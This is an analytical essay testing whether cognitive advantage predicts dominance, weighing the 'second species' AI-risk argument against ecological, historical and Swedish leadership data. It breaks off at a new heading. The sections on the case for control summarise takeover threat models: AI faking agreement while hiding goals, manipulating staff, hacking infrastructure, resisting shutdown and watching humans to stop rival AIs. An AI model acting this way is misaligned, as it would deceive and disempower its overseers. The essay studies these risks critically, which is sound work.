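# Does Cognitive Advantage Predict Dominance? Evidence from Ecology and Human History

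## The argument from human dominance and the terms it uses

The second species argument is that artificial intelligence could take control of the future away from people, by analogy with what people have done to other animals. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that humans are physically weaker than gorillas and tigers, yet the survival of both now depends on human decisions. The usual explanation is that humans are smarter. If that is right, proponents argue, human survival would depend in the same way on the decisions of machines smarter than humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have made their own versions of the argument.

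AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that catalogues arguments about existential risk ("x-risk"), lays the reasoning out in three numbered premises. In substance they are:

1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. This has two parts: (a) when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get it, and (b) the reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
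2. So if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, people will no longer control what happens in the long run, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost.
3. AI will be such a "species": it will overtake humans in cognitive ability.

The claim at issue here is part (b) of the first premise. Hardly anyone disputes that humans usually win when they want a piece of land. The third premise is a forecast about technology, and the second contains a value judgement that fossils and historical records cannot settle. But the second premise also depends on the first. Its "so" holds only if whatever made humans dominant would do the same for anything else that had more of it, and a correct explanation of the human case would not by itself establish that.

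The wording of the premise has also changed. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, attribute human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities". Including coordination is a substantive change because it is an ability of groups, which no individual has alone, however intelligent.

### What "intelligence" runs together

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A footnote rules out broader readings such as "achieving objectives". This exclusion matters because many researchers define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. On that definition the first premise can't be false, since whoever gets their way counts as the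 more intelligent party.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts running into this problem in conversation. When he offered the goal-achieving definition, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that, by the same measure, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, respond to the same confusion by splitting "intelligence" into two concepts, capability and power.

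In the first premise, one of the two produced the other, so they need separate definitions. From here on, a *cognitive advantage* means a lead of one species, group or system over another in learning, planning, inventing or predicting. The definition leaves out winning, so a side can have a cognitive advantage and lose. Otherwise, no one could check the premise against the record.

The term "capability" is also ambiguous. "Humans are smarter than chimpanzees" can refer to a single human's ability to solve problems, to the knowledge that a human group pools and hands down, or to the technology that comes out of that knowledge. These usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, they did not.

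*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) retells the story of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the North West Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and food for three years. No British polar expedition had ever been better equipped. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, the food ran short, and the men set off on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food, in the middle of Netsilik territory. Inuit families had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the name of the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and went on to complete the passage with his crew alive.

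Whether the side with the cognitive advantage did better in this case depends on how the advantage is defined. If it belongs to individuals, it doesn't explain the outcome, because Franklin's men had the same human brains as the Netsilik and two years in which to use them. If it belongs to the group, the side with the advantage did do better, because the Netsilik had centuries of pooled knowledge about that coast and the British had almost none. If it is judged by equipment, the prediction is wrong, unless one counts only equipment suited to the place. Franklin's expedition was not an isolated case. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian desert, poisoned and starved by a seed that local people knew how to make safe, while their companion King survived because the Yantruwanta took him in.

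The example is limited because Franklin and the Netsilik were not fighting over anything, so it concerns survival in a habitat, not power over a rival. Britain in the 1840s was also far more powerful than the Netsilik, even though its sailors lacked their knowledge of seals. Pooled knowledge is specific to particular subjects, so a group can be far ahead in one and helpless in another.

Individual minds also matter, because cumulative culture, the pooled knowledge that builds up over generations, needs minds that can learn and pass things on. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a modelling study, found that social learning took hold reliably only among agents in a middle range of individual capacity. Agents below that range did too little worth copying, and those above it could mostly manage alone. Still, Carlsmith notes that a single human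 without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which counts against any version of the premise that rests on the individual brain alone.

The distinction changes what the third premise requires of AI. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* objects that people measure AI against individual humans, on essays and exams, when human intelligence is mostly collective. If groups with their technology dominate the planet, AI would have to outdo those groups, not just their cleverest members. That is harder to do, but the worry remains. Carlsmith makes the obvious reply that artificial agents can also form groups and build technology.

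### Dominance and its four outcomes

*Dominance* is the power to settle conflicts over resources and the future in one's own favour, whether or not the holder uses that power to harm anyone. It is only one measure of a species' success, and the choice of measure can decide the answer in advance. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that humans grade species on technology and control of the environment, exactly what human intelligence is good at. The ranking reverses if species are graded on persistence, since horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Klotz is right that no measure is neutral, but the second species argument is about who controls whom, which persistence doesn't measure. Horseshoe crabs' long history gives them no control over what people do with their beaches.

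Dominance alone doesn't fix what happens to the weaker side. Four outcomes are possible:

- *Elimination*: the weaker side dies out.
- *Displacement*: it shrinks or loses ground.
- *Subjugation*: it survives under the other side's control.
- *Coexistence*: it persists with its own resources and its own choices.

A single relationship can pass through several of these. Mountain gorillas lost most of their land to people and fell to fewer than 620 animals in the 1980s, according to Senckenberg, the German natural history institution. They have since recovered, and UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* adds up two surveys, 604 animals in the Virunga mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi in Uganda, for a total of 1,063. The gorillas are doing well by headcount, but they recovered under sustained human protection and had no part in the decision to protect them. Senckenberg expects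 that another population, Grauer's gorillas, would probably decline rapidly if people cut back conservation work.

There were about 27 billion chickens in 2023, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, more than three for every human. People decide when nearly all of those birds hatch, what they eat and when they die. Since a species can be among the most numerous on Earth and have no control over its future, population figures can rule out elimination, but we can't use them to distinguish subjugation from coexistence.

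Arguments about AI often shift between these outcomes. The AI Impacts page mentions both humans controlling the world and humans driving other species extinct. Carlsmith's report is about permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Grace and Young list the objection that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually regained independence. This counts against elimination but much less against subjugation. An essay in Noema magazine argues that even if AI became better than humans at almost any cognitive task, several further checkpoints would still lie on the path to human extinction. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that control would be equally hard to take.

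### Four things "predict" could mean

Consider a large number of encounters between two species or two societies. For one side in each encounter, let C mean that it had the cognitive advantage and D that it came to dominate. The claim that cognition predicts dominance could mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that C and D are correlated across cases. D is more probable with C than without it, meaning that smarter sides win more often. Exceptions don't refute this, and the correlation might not be causal, since something else could produce both the cognitive lead and the victory.

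A much stronger claim is that a cognitive advantage is sufficient for dominance, so that the probability of D given C is 1. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and counterexamples are easy to find. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. A defender can answer that the advantage counts only above some threshold. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests roughly this view. It says that the smarter animal does not generally win in nature, but that there may be a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals. It leaves open whether a second such divide lies between humans and future AI. The threshold version avoids the counterexamples, but it rests on a single case, since humans are the only species known to have crossed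 the threshold.

If cognitive advantage is instead a necessary condition for dominance, no side dominates without it, so the probability of D without C is zero. Any case of a less capable side dominating would refute this claim. Even if true, the claim would give little support to the second species argument, because it would mean that an AI without a cognitive lead could not dominate people but leave open what an AI with one would do.

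Finally, the effect of cognition might depend on other factors. The difference that C makes to the probability of D would then be large in some circumstances, nil in others, and perhaps negative where the disadvantages of a big brain outweigh its benefits. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, found a dependence of this kind in a computer simulation, though they measured task performance rather than dominance. On easy tasks, it hardly mattered how the simulated agents learned. On hard tasks, the populations that did best consisted of highly intelligent individuals who rarely came up with anything new and mostly recombined what others already knew.

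The level of comparison matters for all four. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, claims that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. The national figures are contested, but Patel's illustration doesn't depend on them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire.

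As AI Impacts words it, the argument needs cognitive advantage to be close to sufficient for dominance, since its second premise is that humans *will* lose control. A case for caution can rest on a much weaker claim, because a risk of catastrophe can be serious without being certain. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight" and bases the report's risk estimate on a separate argument with six premises. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later.

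### Which cases to compare, and on what

Estimating a probability for a new encounter from past ones requires choosing which past encounters count. This set is the *reference class*, and the estimate depends heavily on it. One objection, raised in the LessWrong post, is that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one. Adding wolves, tigers and gorillas to the list of species that humans dominate provides less evidence than it seems to, because humans are the dominant species in every case and developed their abilities only once. If the class is all pairs of animal species that share a habitat, intelligence looks nearly irrelevant. Chimpanzees, for example, live alongside leopards and are sometimes killed by them. Encounters between human societies have more varied outcomes, but the individual brains on both sides are alike, so these encounters can only test advantages that belong to groups.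 Since no single class is the right one, it is more informative to use several and ask what else differed between the cases.

That "what else" is what the term *structural conditions* covers: the features of an encounter other than intelligence that could have decided it.

| Structural condition | What to ask of each case |
|---|---|
| Overlap in resources | Do both sides live off the same things in the same way? |
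| Dependence | Does either side need the other alive, and for how long? |
| Numbers and growth | How many are there on each side, and how fast can they replace losses? |
| Technology | What tools and weapons does each side have, and can the other side copy them? |
| Coordination and allies | Does each side act as one, and who else joins in? |
| Exposure to disease | Does one side carry infections that the other has never met? |
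| Cost of retaliation | How much damage can the losing side still do? |

Two of these, technology and coordination, are hard to separate from intelligence because they are partly products of it. Counting them as separate causes understates the role of cognition, but counting them as part of intelligence brings back the circular reasoning that Patel described, in which whoever wins is judged to have been smarter. The sensible course is to ask in each case where the tool or alliance came from. Amundsen's fur clothing was decisive, for example, but his crew had been taught to make it, so it does not show that they were more inventive than the people who taught them.

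People design, train and deploy AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. The table omits this feature of the AI case because the human–chimpanzee comparison has no equivalent. Carlsmith considers the difference a more important weakness in the analogy than the mice, but adds that whether such control will be enough is very much a further question.

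## The case that superior intelligence brings control

People who take the second species argument seriously know that humans will build the machines. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, likens the arrival of superintelligent AI to that of a superior alien civilisation, but notes that people have some say over AI. Russell worries that they are making little use of it. In a mock email exchange, aliens warn that they will land in thirty to fifty years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply.

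Russell defines the gorilla problem, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, as the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Humans could lose supremacy but keep autonomy, in which case they would coexist with the machines. If they lost both, the machines would control them. Russell expects the stakes to be high because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence.

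In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) compares the brains of Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 word-symbols, and the physicist Edward Witten. The two brains are built in much the same way, and Bostrom argues that their differences can't be very complicated, because only about 250,000 generations separate both from their last common ancestor. He concludes that relatively minor changes took our lineage from using broken branches to building ballistic missiles, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could matter as much.

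Later in the talk, Bostrom takes up the obvious suggestion that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. Why, he asks, didn't the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals switch off humanity? They had reasons to, and human bodies have an off switch too, as he shows by pretending to choke. His answer is that humans are "an intelligent adversary" who foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. (The Neanderthal half of the example assumes that modern humans outthought them, which is a matter of dispute.)

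*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) breaks the analogy into four steps. First, people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems much better than humans at using general cognitive skills. Second, these systems pursue large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour. Third, these goals differ by default from what people want, because human wants are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Fourth, the systems gain control, though Ngo says this step depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand and constrain it, and how well they coordinate.

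Ngo also specifies which abilities matter, saying that AIs would overtake people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". This answers an objection on the AI Impacts page, that calculators outperform every human at arithmetic but don't dominate anyone, because people don't run the world by doing arithmetic.

The shortest version of the argument is in a 2024 essay by Carlsmith. Its premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith again concedes that the logic is not airtight and values it as an intuition pump. The premise assumes that the new species is more powerful, so the argument skips the step from smarter to more powerful, which is the one at issue here. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds another missing premise, that if the AIs' goals conflict with human interests, people won't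 be able to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most confident case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in the magazine The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, identifies three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The book's sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose". According to the online summary from its publisher, Little, Brown, superintelligences would beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

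### How better planning could turn into control

All these versions rely on roughly the same mechanism, which begins with a better planner foreseeing resistance. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI still weaker than people would have reason to hide any goal that conflicted with theirs, and even to fake agreement, until it could win. People would then discover the conflict only when it was too late to do much about it.

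A better planner also finds more routes to the same end. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the chess program Stockfish, which checkmates a human opponent whatever the human tries, short of turning the program off. Bostrom imagines an AI with no network connection that talks an employee into helping it, or hands over the blueprint for a useful technology with a hidden side effect. Bengio and colleagues add that an AI without a body could pay people to carry out tasks, hack infrastructure or covertly influence leaders.

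Many of these routes depend on things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power and staying switched on. AI researchers call these instrumental goals, because the agent wants them only as means to something else. Carlsmith's earlier report also relies on the idea that agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans.

Finally, resources bring in more resources. An AI with more computers can run more copies of itself, and the copies can earn money or write better software. Over time, even a small difference in growth rates can produce a large lead. If two sides start level and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first is about ten times the size of the second after 50 years. But the lead keeps growing like this only if extra resources continue to produce enough growth, and if the slower side can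 neither copy the faster one nor cut off its supplies.

The chess comparison leaves out some of these conditions. Chess players start with equal forces, whereas a new AI would start in a world where people own the chips and the power stations. Bengio and colleagues call the actions open to an agent its *affordances*, and note that a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent that person is. So the mechanism needs both intelligence and some means of acting on the world. They think an internet connection would provide extensive means, because the head of an organisation could already do the whole job remotely.

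### Why the argument needs no hatred

Under this mechanism, an AI could seek control without disliking people or enjoying ruling them. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to solve a hard mathematical problem. The most effective method might be to turn the planet into a giant computer, and people would be a threat because they could interrupt the work. Bostrom calls such examples cartoons, but they illustrate how control could be useful to an AI that doesn't want it for its own sake.

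Yudkowsky and Soares explain the same point by splitting intelligence into prediction and steering. Minds that become very good at prediction tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict. But they can still steer toward different goals, just as two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. More training will tend to correct an AI's mistakes about the world, but it won't automatically correct an aim that people dislike. Bengio and colleagues cite the current mass extinction as a real case of harm without malice, since humans are causing it unintentionally.

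Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, which criticizes the book, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering the world, then anything intelligent enough shapes the world by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them. Patel's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals has much the same problem.

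Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good prediction itself takes steering. A physicist who wants to predict something new has to design an experiment, notice if it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. That seems right, but their argument also needs the predictor to have a lasting goal for the world outside the laboratory, and planning an experiment doesn't obviously require one. Bengio and colleagues share much of the fear but think people can separate prediction from such goals, and they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

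The case is therefore about capable agents. Whether capability leads to agency is a separate question, but it may not matter much in practice because, according to the same paper, the leading AI companies are building agents on purpose.

### An invader in the human niche

Bengio and colleagues accept that humans and AIs might strike a bargain, as human groups often do and some species do in effect, but they think such arrangements depend on mutual benefit or a balance of power. A predator that lives off one kind of prey would starve if it wiped that prey out. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one side no longer needs the other and can defeat it with high certainty, neither condition holds, so a deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI was able to take over.

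They suggest invasive species as a better analogy than predators. Predator and prey occupy different niches, whereas companies explicitly design AI to do what people do. An invader with large structural advantages tends to push native species into a diminished role, if they survive at all, and they have no separate niche to fall back on. In the terms used here, the likely outcomes are displacement and elimination.

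The invasive-species argument differs from the gorilla problem because it doesn't depend on intelligence. Invasive plants and mussels displace other species by growing faster, having fewer enemies or using the same resource more efficiently, not by outthinking them. An AI that was merely cheaper and faster to copy than a human worker could displace humans in the same way. The argument can therefore hold even if intelligence has little to do with dominance in nature, but it is no evidence that intelligence brings control.

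The niche argument is weakest where it treats doing the same tasks as living off the same resources. People need food and water, while AI systems need chips and electricity, and an AI that does an accountant's work takes none of the accountant's food. The overlap is indirect, because the accountant buys food with wages, and data centres and farms can compete for land, water and energy. The mathematics of competitive exclusion depends on the extent of this overlap, which is an economic question. AI also currently needs humans to supply its parts, while an invasive mussel has no such dependence on native species. Bengio and colleagues reply only that a rogue AI could magnify its power while still depending on human labour.

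### The threshold reply to elephants and moths

If intelligence brings much control only above some threshold, we can't learn from elephants and moths what happens above it, because both fall below it. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws and their prey evolved shells, horns and venom. An observer then would have had little reason to expect intelligence to bring the control that humans later gained.

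Cumulative culture could plausibly explain such a threshold. Being slightly more intelligent makes little difference if discoveries are lost when the individuals who made them die, but once know-how accumulates across generations, better learners gain more from it.

In a slightly different reply, a reader commenting in The Argument says that other factors outweigh small differences in intelligence and that only large gaps are decisive. But if a large gap were enough, elephants would dominate moths, and they don't. The threshold reply can explain this case, because elephants would be below the threshold, but it doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would dominate humans, because both would be above it. A defender therefore has to claim both that intelligence brings little control below the threshold and that more intelligence keeps bringing more control above it.

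In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) rejects the second half of the analogy, arguing that the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one that can't be repeated. This is a good objection to the simple analogy, but it doesn't settle the matter, because going from one to a hundred could also be decisive. The Spanish conquests in the Americas might suggest this, though there the lead belonged to whole societies and other conditions differed too.

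The threshold reply has little evidence behind it because humans are its only case. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating from few cases, gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. Someone with no prior opinion on whether crossing the threshold leads to dominance would start at 1/2 and move to 2/3 after one success in one trial. Even that update assumes the human case was a fair test of intelligence. Humans are also the only species with fully symbolic language and with cumulative culture on anything like our scale, and either could explain their success equally well.

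Evidence can still test this reply. If the threshold lies in the individual brain, control should follow fairly soon after the brain appears. Bostrom's own timescale fits this poorly. If the Earth's history were squeezed into a year, humans would have existed for ten minutes and industry for two seconds, so people went without industry for more than 99% of their history. They had displaced other species long before it, probably including many large mammals, but a long delay between the brain and most of its power would suggest that the threshold lies in what groups accumulate. Bostrom would answer that technology is only the proximate cause and the brain the ultimate one, and *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) also credits the brain with complex social organisation. That is a good argument that human brains were necessary, but it doesn't show that they were sufficient, since people had them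 long before they had most of their power.

A second species above the line would be more informative. If Neanderthals were as capable as modern humans, a cognitive lead doesn't explain their disappearance. The most direct evidence against the reply would be AI systems that plan and invent better than whole human organisations, have ample freedom to pursue their own goals, and still fail to gain lasting control. Systems that people tightly restrict, or that have no such goals, would not test it.

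## The case that intelligence does not predict dominance

While he was head of AI at Meta, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argued on Twitter that intelligence and dominance are separate, and that humans will remain the "apex species" even once machines are smarter. He said some people want to dominate others because humans evolved in social hierarchies. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves also live in hierarchies and have a similar drive, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. LeCun expects people to build AI that resembles a politician's adviser, who may well be smarter than the politician but doesn't want the job.

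Part of this argument is about motives, but a conflicting goal would be enough without any drive to dominate, as Bostrom's mathematical AI illustrated. LeCun assumes that developers will know how to build his adviser without such a goal, which his opponents doubt. Dictators have also often started out as trusted subordinates. An AI hiding such a goal could make itself so useful that people willingly handed decisions over to it.

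Even a loyal adviser can end up setting the agenda. Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child king such as Henry VI of England, who had official power but would have struggled to use it in his own interests because his advisers were so much more competent.

LeCun's other claim is factual: even among humans, the smartest people are not the ones in charge.

### Who holds power in Sweden

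Sweden is a good place to check this because its military tested nearly every young man at about age 18 for decades. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used data on 1.3 million men and compared the results of the about 26,000 who later became chief executives with those of the rest. Each conscript took a written test of cognitive ability. A psychologist also interviewed him and scored his "noncognitive ability", which includes emotional stability, persistence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

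The median chief executive of a large company, meaning one with assets above about $1.3 billion, had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, and fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5%. They stood out more in noncognitive ability, with the median executive scoring higher than 92% of men. Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive: 58% for noncognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. By their estimate, an extra centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points.

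The right mix of traits was still far from enough to make a man an executive at a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better mix than the median large-company executive, and those in lower management jobs outnumbered such executives by more than 100 to one. Among chief executives, the three traits together explained only about 9% of the variation in pay.

The pattern in politics is similar. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same kind of military records and found that average cognitive scores rise at every step from failed candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, or roughly the 75th and 80th percentiles on a normal curve. Family background doesn't explain most of this, since politicians also clearly outscored their own siblings.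 But doctors had the highest cognitive scores of all the occupations compared. Lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored the mayors, though the academics had some of the lowest leadership scores.

LeCun is therefore right that the smartest people don't rule, at least in Sweden. Cognitive ability correlates with power but is nowhere near sufficient for it. If the scores of members of parliament had the same spread as everyone else's but averaged 0.84 standard deviations higher, a man two standard deviations above average would be about five times as likely to enter parliament as an average man.

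### Why Sweden may be a poor guide to AI

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar argument from differences in intelligence among people. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. A defender of the second species argument can answer that humans are too similar to one another for such comparisons to show much. AI Impacts doubts this because human ability varies widely in chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. But much of the difference between chess players comes from practice, and an AI could still surpass the best humans by much more than they surpass other people.

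I think the bigger problem is that Swedes compete for power under rules that other people enforce. A brilliant doctor can't use her intelligence to take over the local government, because there are elections, courts and police. An AI would also start out under rules, probably stricter ones. AI Impacts imagines AI systems that can't own property or vote, earn no wages and are distrusted everywhere, and suggests that these limits could keep them from gaining much power. We can't tell from the Swedish data whether such rules would hold against an AI much better than the enforcers at finding ways around them.

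AI Impacts also distinguishes two claims. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share of it later. The second is that the more intelligent side will gain a larger share later even if its rival starts with more of everything else. The earlier point that resources bring in more resources supports only the first claim, which initially favours people. For AI to win, the second claim has to be true, and AI Impacts sees no theoretical reason to expect it. Better planning is one possible reason, but nobody has measured how large a head start it can overcome.

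Companies, which have a cognitive advantage as groups, are also an awkward case for the argument. AI Impacts restates the case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Large companies pursue goals that differ from society's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual. Yet people generally regard them as a manageable problem. The reason seems to be that companies consist of people, who can rein them in. If so, the difference between a company and a dangerous AI is dependence on humans, a structural condition that has little to do with how intelligent either one is.

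### Elephants, gnats and leopards

The animal kingdom seems to offer plenty of evidence against the first premise. The standard example is that elephants don't rule insects, and AI Impacts adds that elephants have no obviously greater control over the environment than gnats. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author claims no expertise in zoology, also reports knowing of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem.

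Defenders usually reply that intelligence matters only above a threshold. A simpler reply is that elephants and gnats are a bad test. They want almost none of the same things, so there is no conflict that an elephant could use its intelligence to win, and it would gain nothing from governing gnats.

Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test, because a leopard may want to eat the chimpanzee. The smarter animal has something to gain by winning, but it doesn't reliably win. One commenter on the post suggests this is because intelligence becomes much more useful once a species can make better weapons than other animals are born with. In a world with no metal, where other animals had formidable natural weapons, human-level intelligence might not make up for the drawbacks of a big brain. Other commenters think a bow and arrow would be enough, or that shelter and stored food mattered first. None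 of them offers much evidence, but in all their explanations, intelligence brings dominance only where a species can turn ideas into physical things.

AI Impacts also stresses the importance of pooled knowledge. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The same reasoning limits what one very clever machine could do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be able to match the whole project by itself. This is a strong objection to stories in which a single system slightly above human level quickly builds new superweapons. The objection is much weaker if there are millions of copies, and AI Impacts itself guesses that AI systems would be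 better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

### How often the stronger side attacks

A different objection concerns what AI would do with its power, even if it might become far more powerful than people. Brennan-Marquez argues in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on AI, that most relations between powerful agents with conflicting goals settle into one of three patterns. In mutualism, both sides gain, as people and their gut bacteria do. In avoidance, each side finds it easier to keep away from the other. Jellyfish and swimmers sometimes hurt each other, for example, but people mostly swim somewhere else. The third pattern, indifference, is the most common, and Brennan-Marquez thinks the relation between humans and plankton may be the best model for how AI would treat us.

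Attack is often a bad choice because the victim adapts. Brennan-Marquez argues that destroying an opponent tends to become harder and more harmful to the attacker as the campaign goes on, because desperate groups retaliate and sabotage, and even small ones can do a lot of damage. Criminal gangs and rival companies therefore often divide up a market instead of trying to destroy each other.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post points to a model of this kind of restraint, the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. In its standard form, two animals meet over a resource worth V. A "hawk" fights for it and a "dove" backs down. Two doves get half the resource each on average, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C. If p is the share of hawks in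 the population, the average payoffs are:

- for a hawk, p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- for a dove, (1 − p)V/2

In the Hawk-Dove game, hawks fight over a resource and doves retreat from hawks. The two do equally well when the share of hawks equals the benefit of the resource divided by the harm of an injury. If an injury does five times as much harm as the resource does good, a fifth of the animals will be hawks, and only one meeting in 25 will turn into a fight. The smarter player doesn't always win such games. In the human version, called Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who visibly can't swerve beats a rational opponent who can.

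In the model, restraint breaks down when V is at least as large as C, because everyone then does best as a hawk. A side that can attack with little risk of injury faces a small C, so we can infer little from the restraint of evenly matched stags about an encounter in which one side is overwhelmingly stronger.

Brennan-Marquez then treats the record as a base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in past cases. On this argument, catastrophic outcomes should be unlikely between humans and AI because they are rare among all relations between species. The conclusion depends heavily on which cases the count includes. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of species. In 950 pairs, the two species want different things and leave each other alone. In the other 50, they want the same land, and the stronger species takes it in 45. That is 4.5% of all pairs, but 90% of the pairs that want the same land.

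| Invented example | Pairs | Stronger species takes the land | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Pairs that want the same land | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Adding 9,000 pairs of humans and plankton species would lower the overall rate to 0.45% and leave the 90% unchanged. The low figure is right for someone who knows only that both species in a pair exist, but we know more than that about AI. We need the probability of a serious clash between AI and people, multiplied by the probability that people would lose it, and counting plankton doesn't help us estimate either one.

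The 90% figure doesn't support the second species argument either, because it is the success rate of the stronger species, which may not be the smarter one. If strength and intelligence were unrelated, the smarter species would be the stronger one in about 25 of the 50 contested pairs. It would win about 22.5 of those and 2.5 of the other 25, for a total of about half the pairs, the same as chance.

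Brennan-Marquez expects the objection that AI would be far more capable than any animal, and answers that greater capability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack. If people invented a device that could kill whole schools of jellyfish, they might still prefer to deal only with the few that got in their way. The choice depends on which option takes less effort, and capability alone doesn't determine that. This is correct, because greater capability can leave the easiest option unchanged. If attack takes 100 units of effort and avoidance takes 40, a tenfold gain in capability that cuts both to a tenth leaves avoidance easier, at 4 units against 10. But there is no reason to expect both to fall at the same rate, and if attack fell to 3 units instead, it would be easier than avoidance.

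Leaving people alone also carries a risk that leaving jellyfish alone doesn't. *But why would the AI kill us?*, another LessWrong post, argues that people left alone could build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. To prevent that, the first AI would have to watch everyone closely while they tried to evade its surveillance, and getting rid of them might be much easier. Milder measures, such as controlling the supply of advanced chips, might be enough, but they would still take an important choice away from people.

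Brennan-Marquez also counts as harmless some outcomes that would confirm the fears behind the argument, such as domestication. Bengal cats no longer have to hunt for food, which Brennan-Marquez sees as an improvement in their lives. Even if it is, the cats live under human control, so they are subjugated. Plankton are in a somewhat similar position. People ignore them, but plankton have no say in what people do to the sea. The essay gives some reason to think that extinction is less likely than the second species argument suggests, but much less reason to think that people would keep control of their future.

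### Lasting a long time and winning a contest

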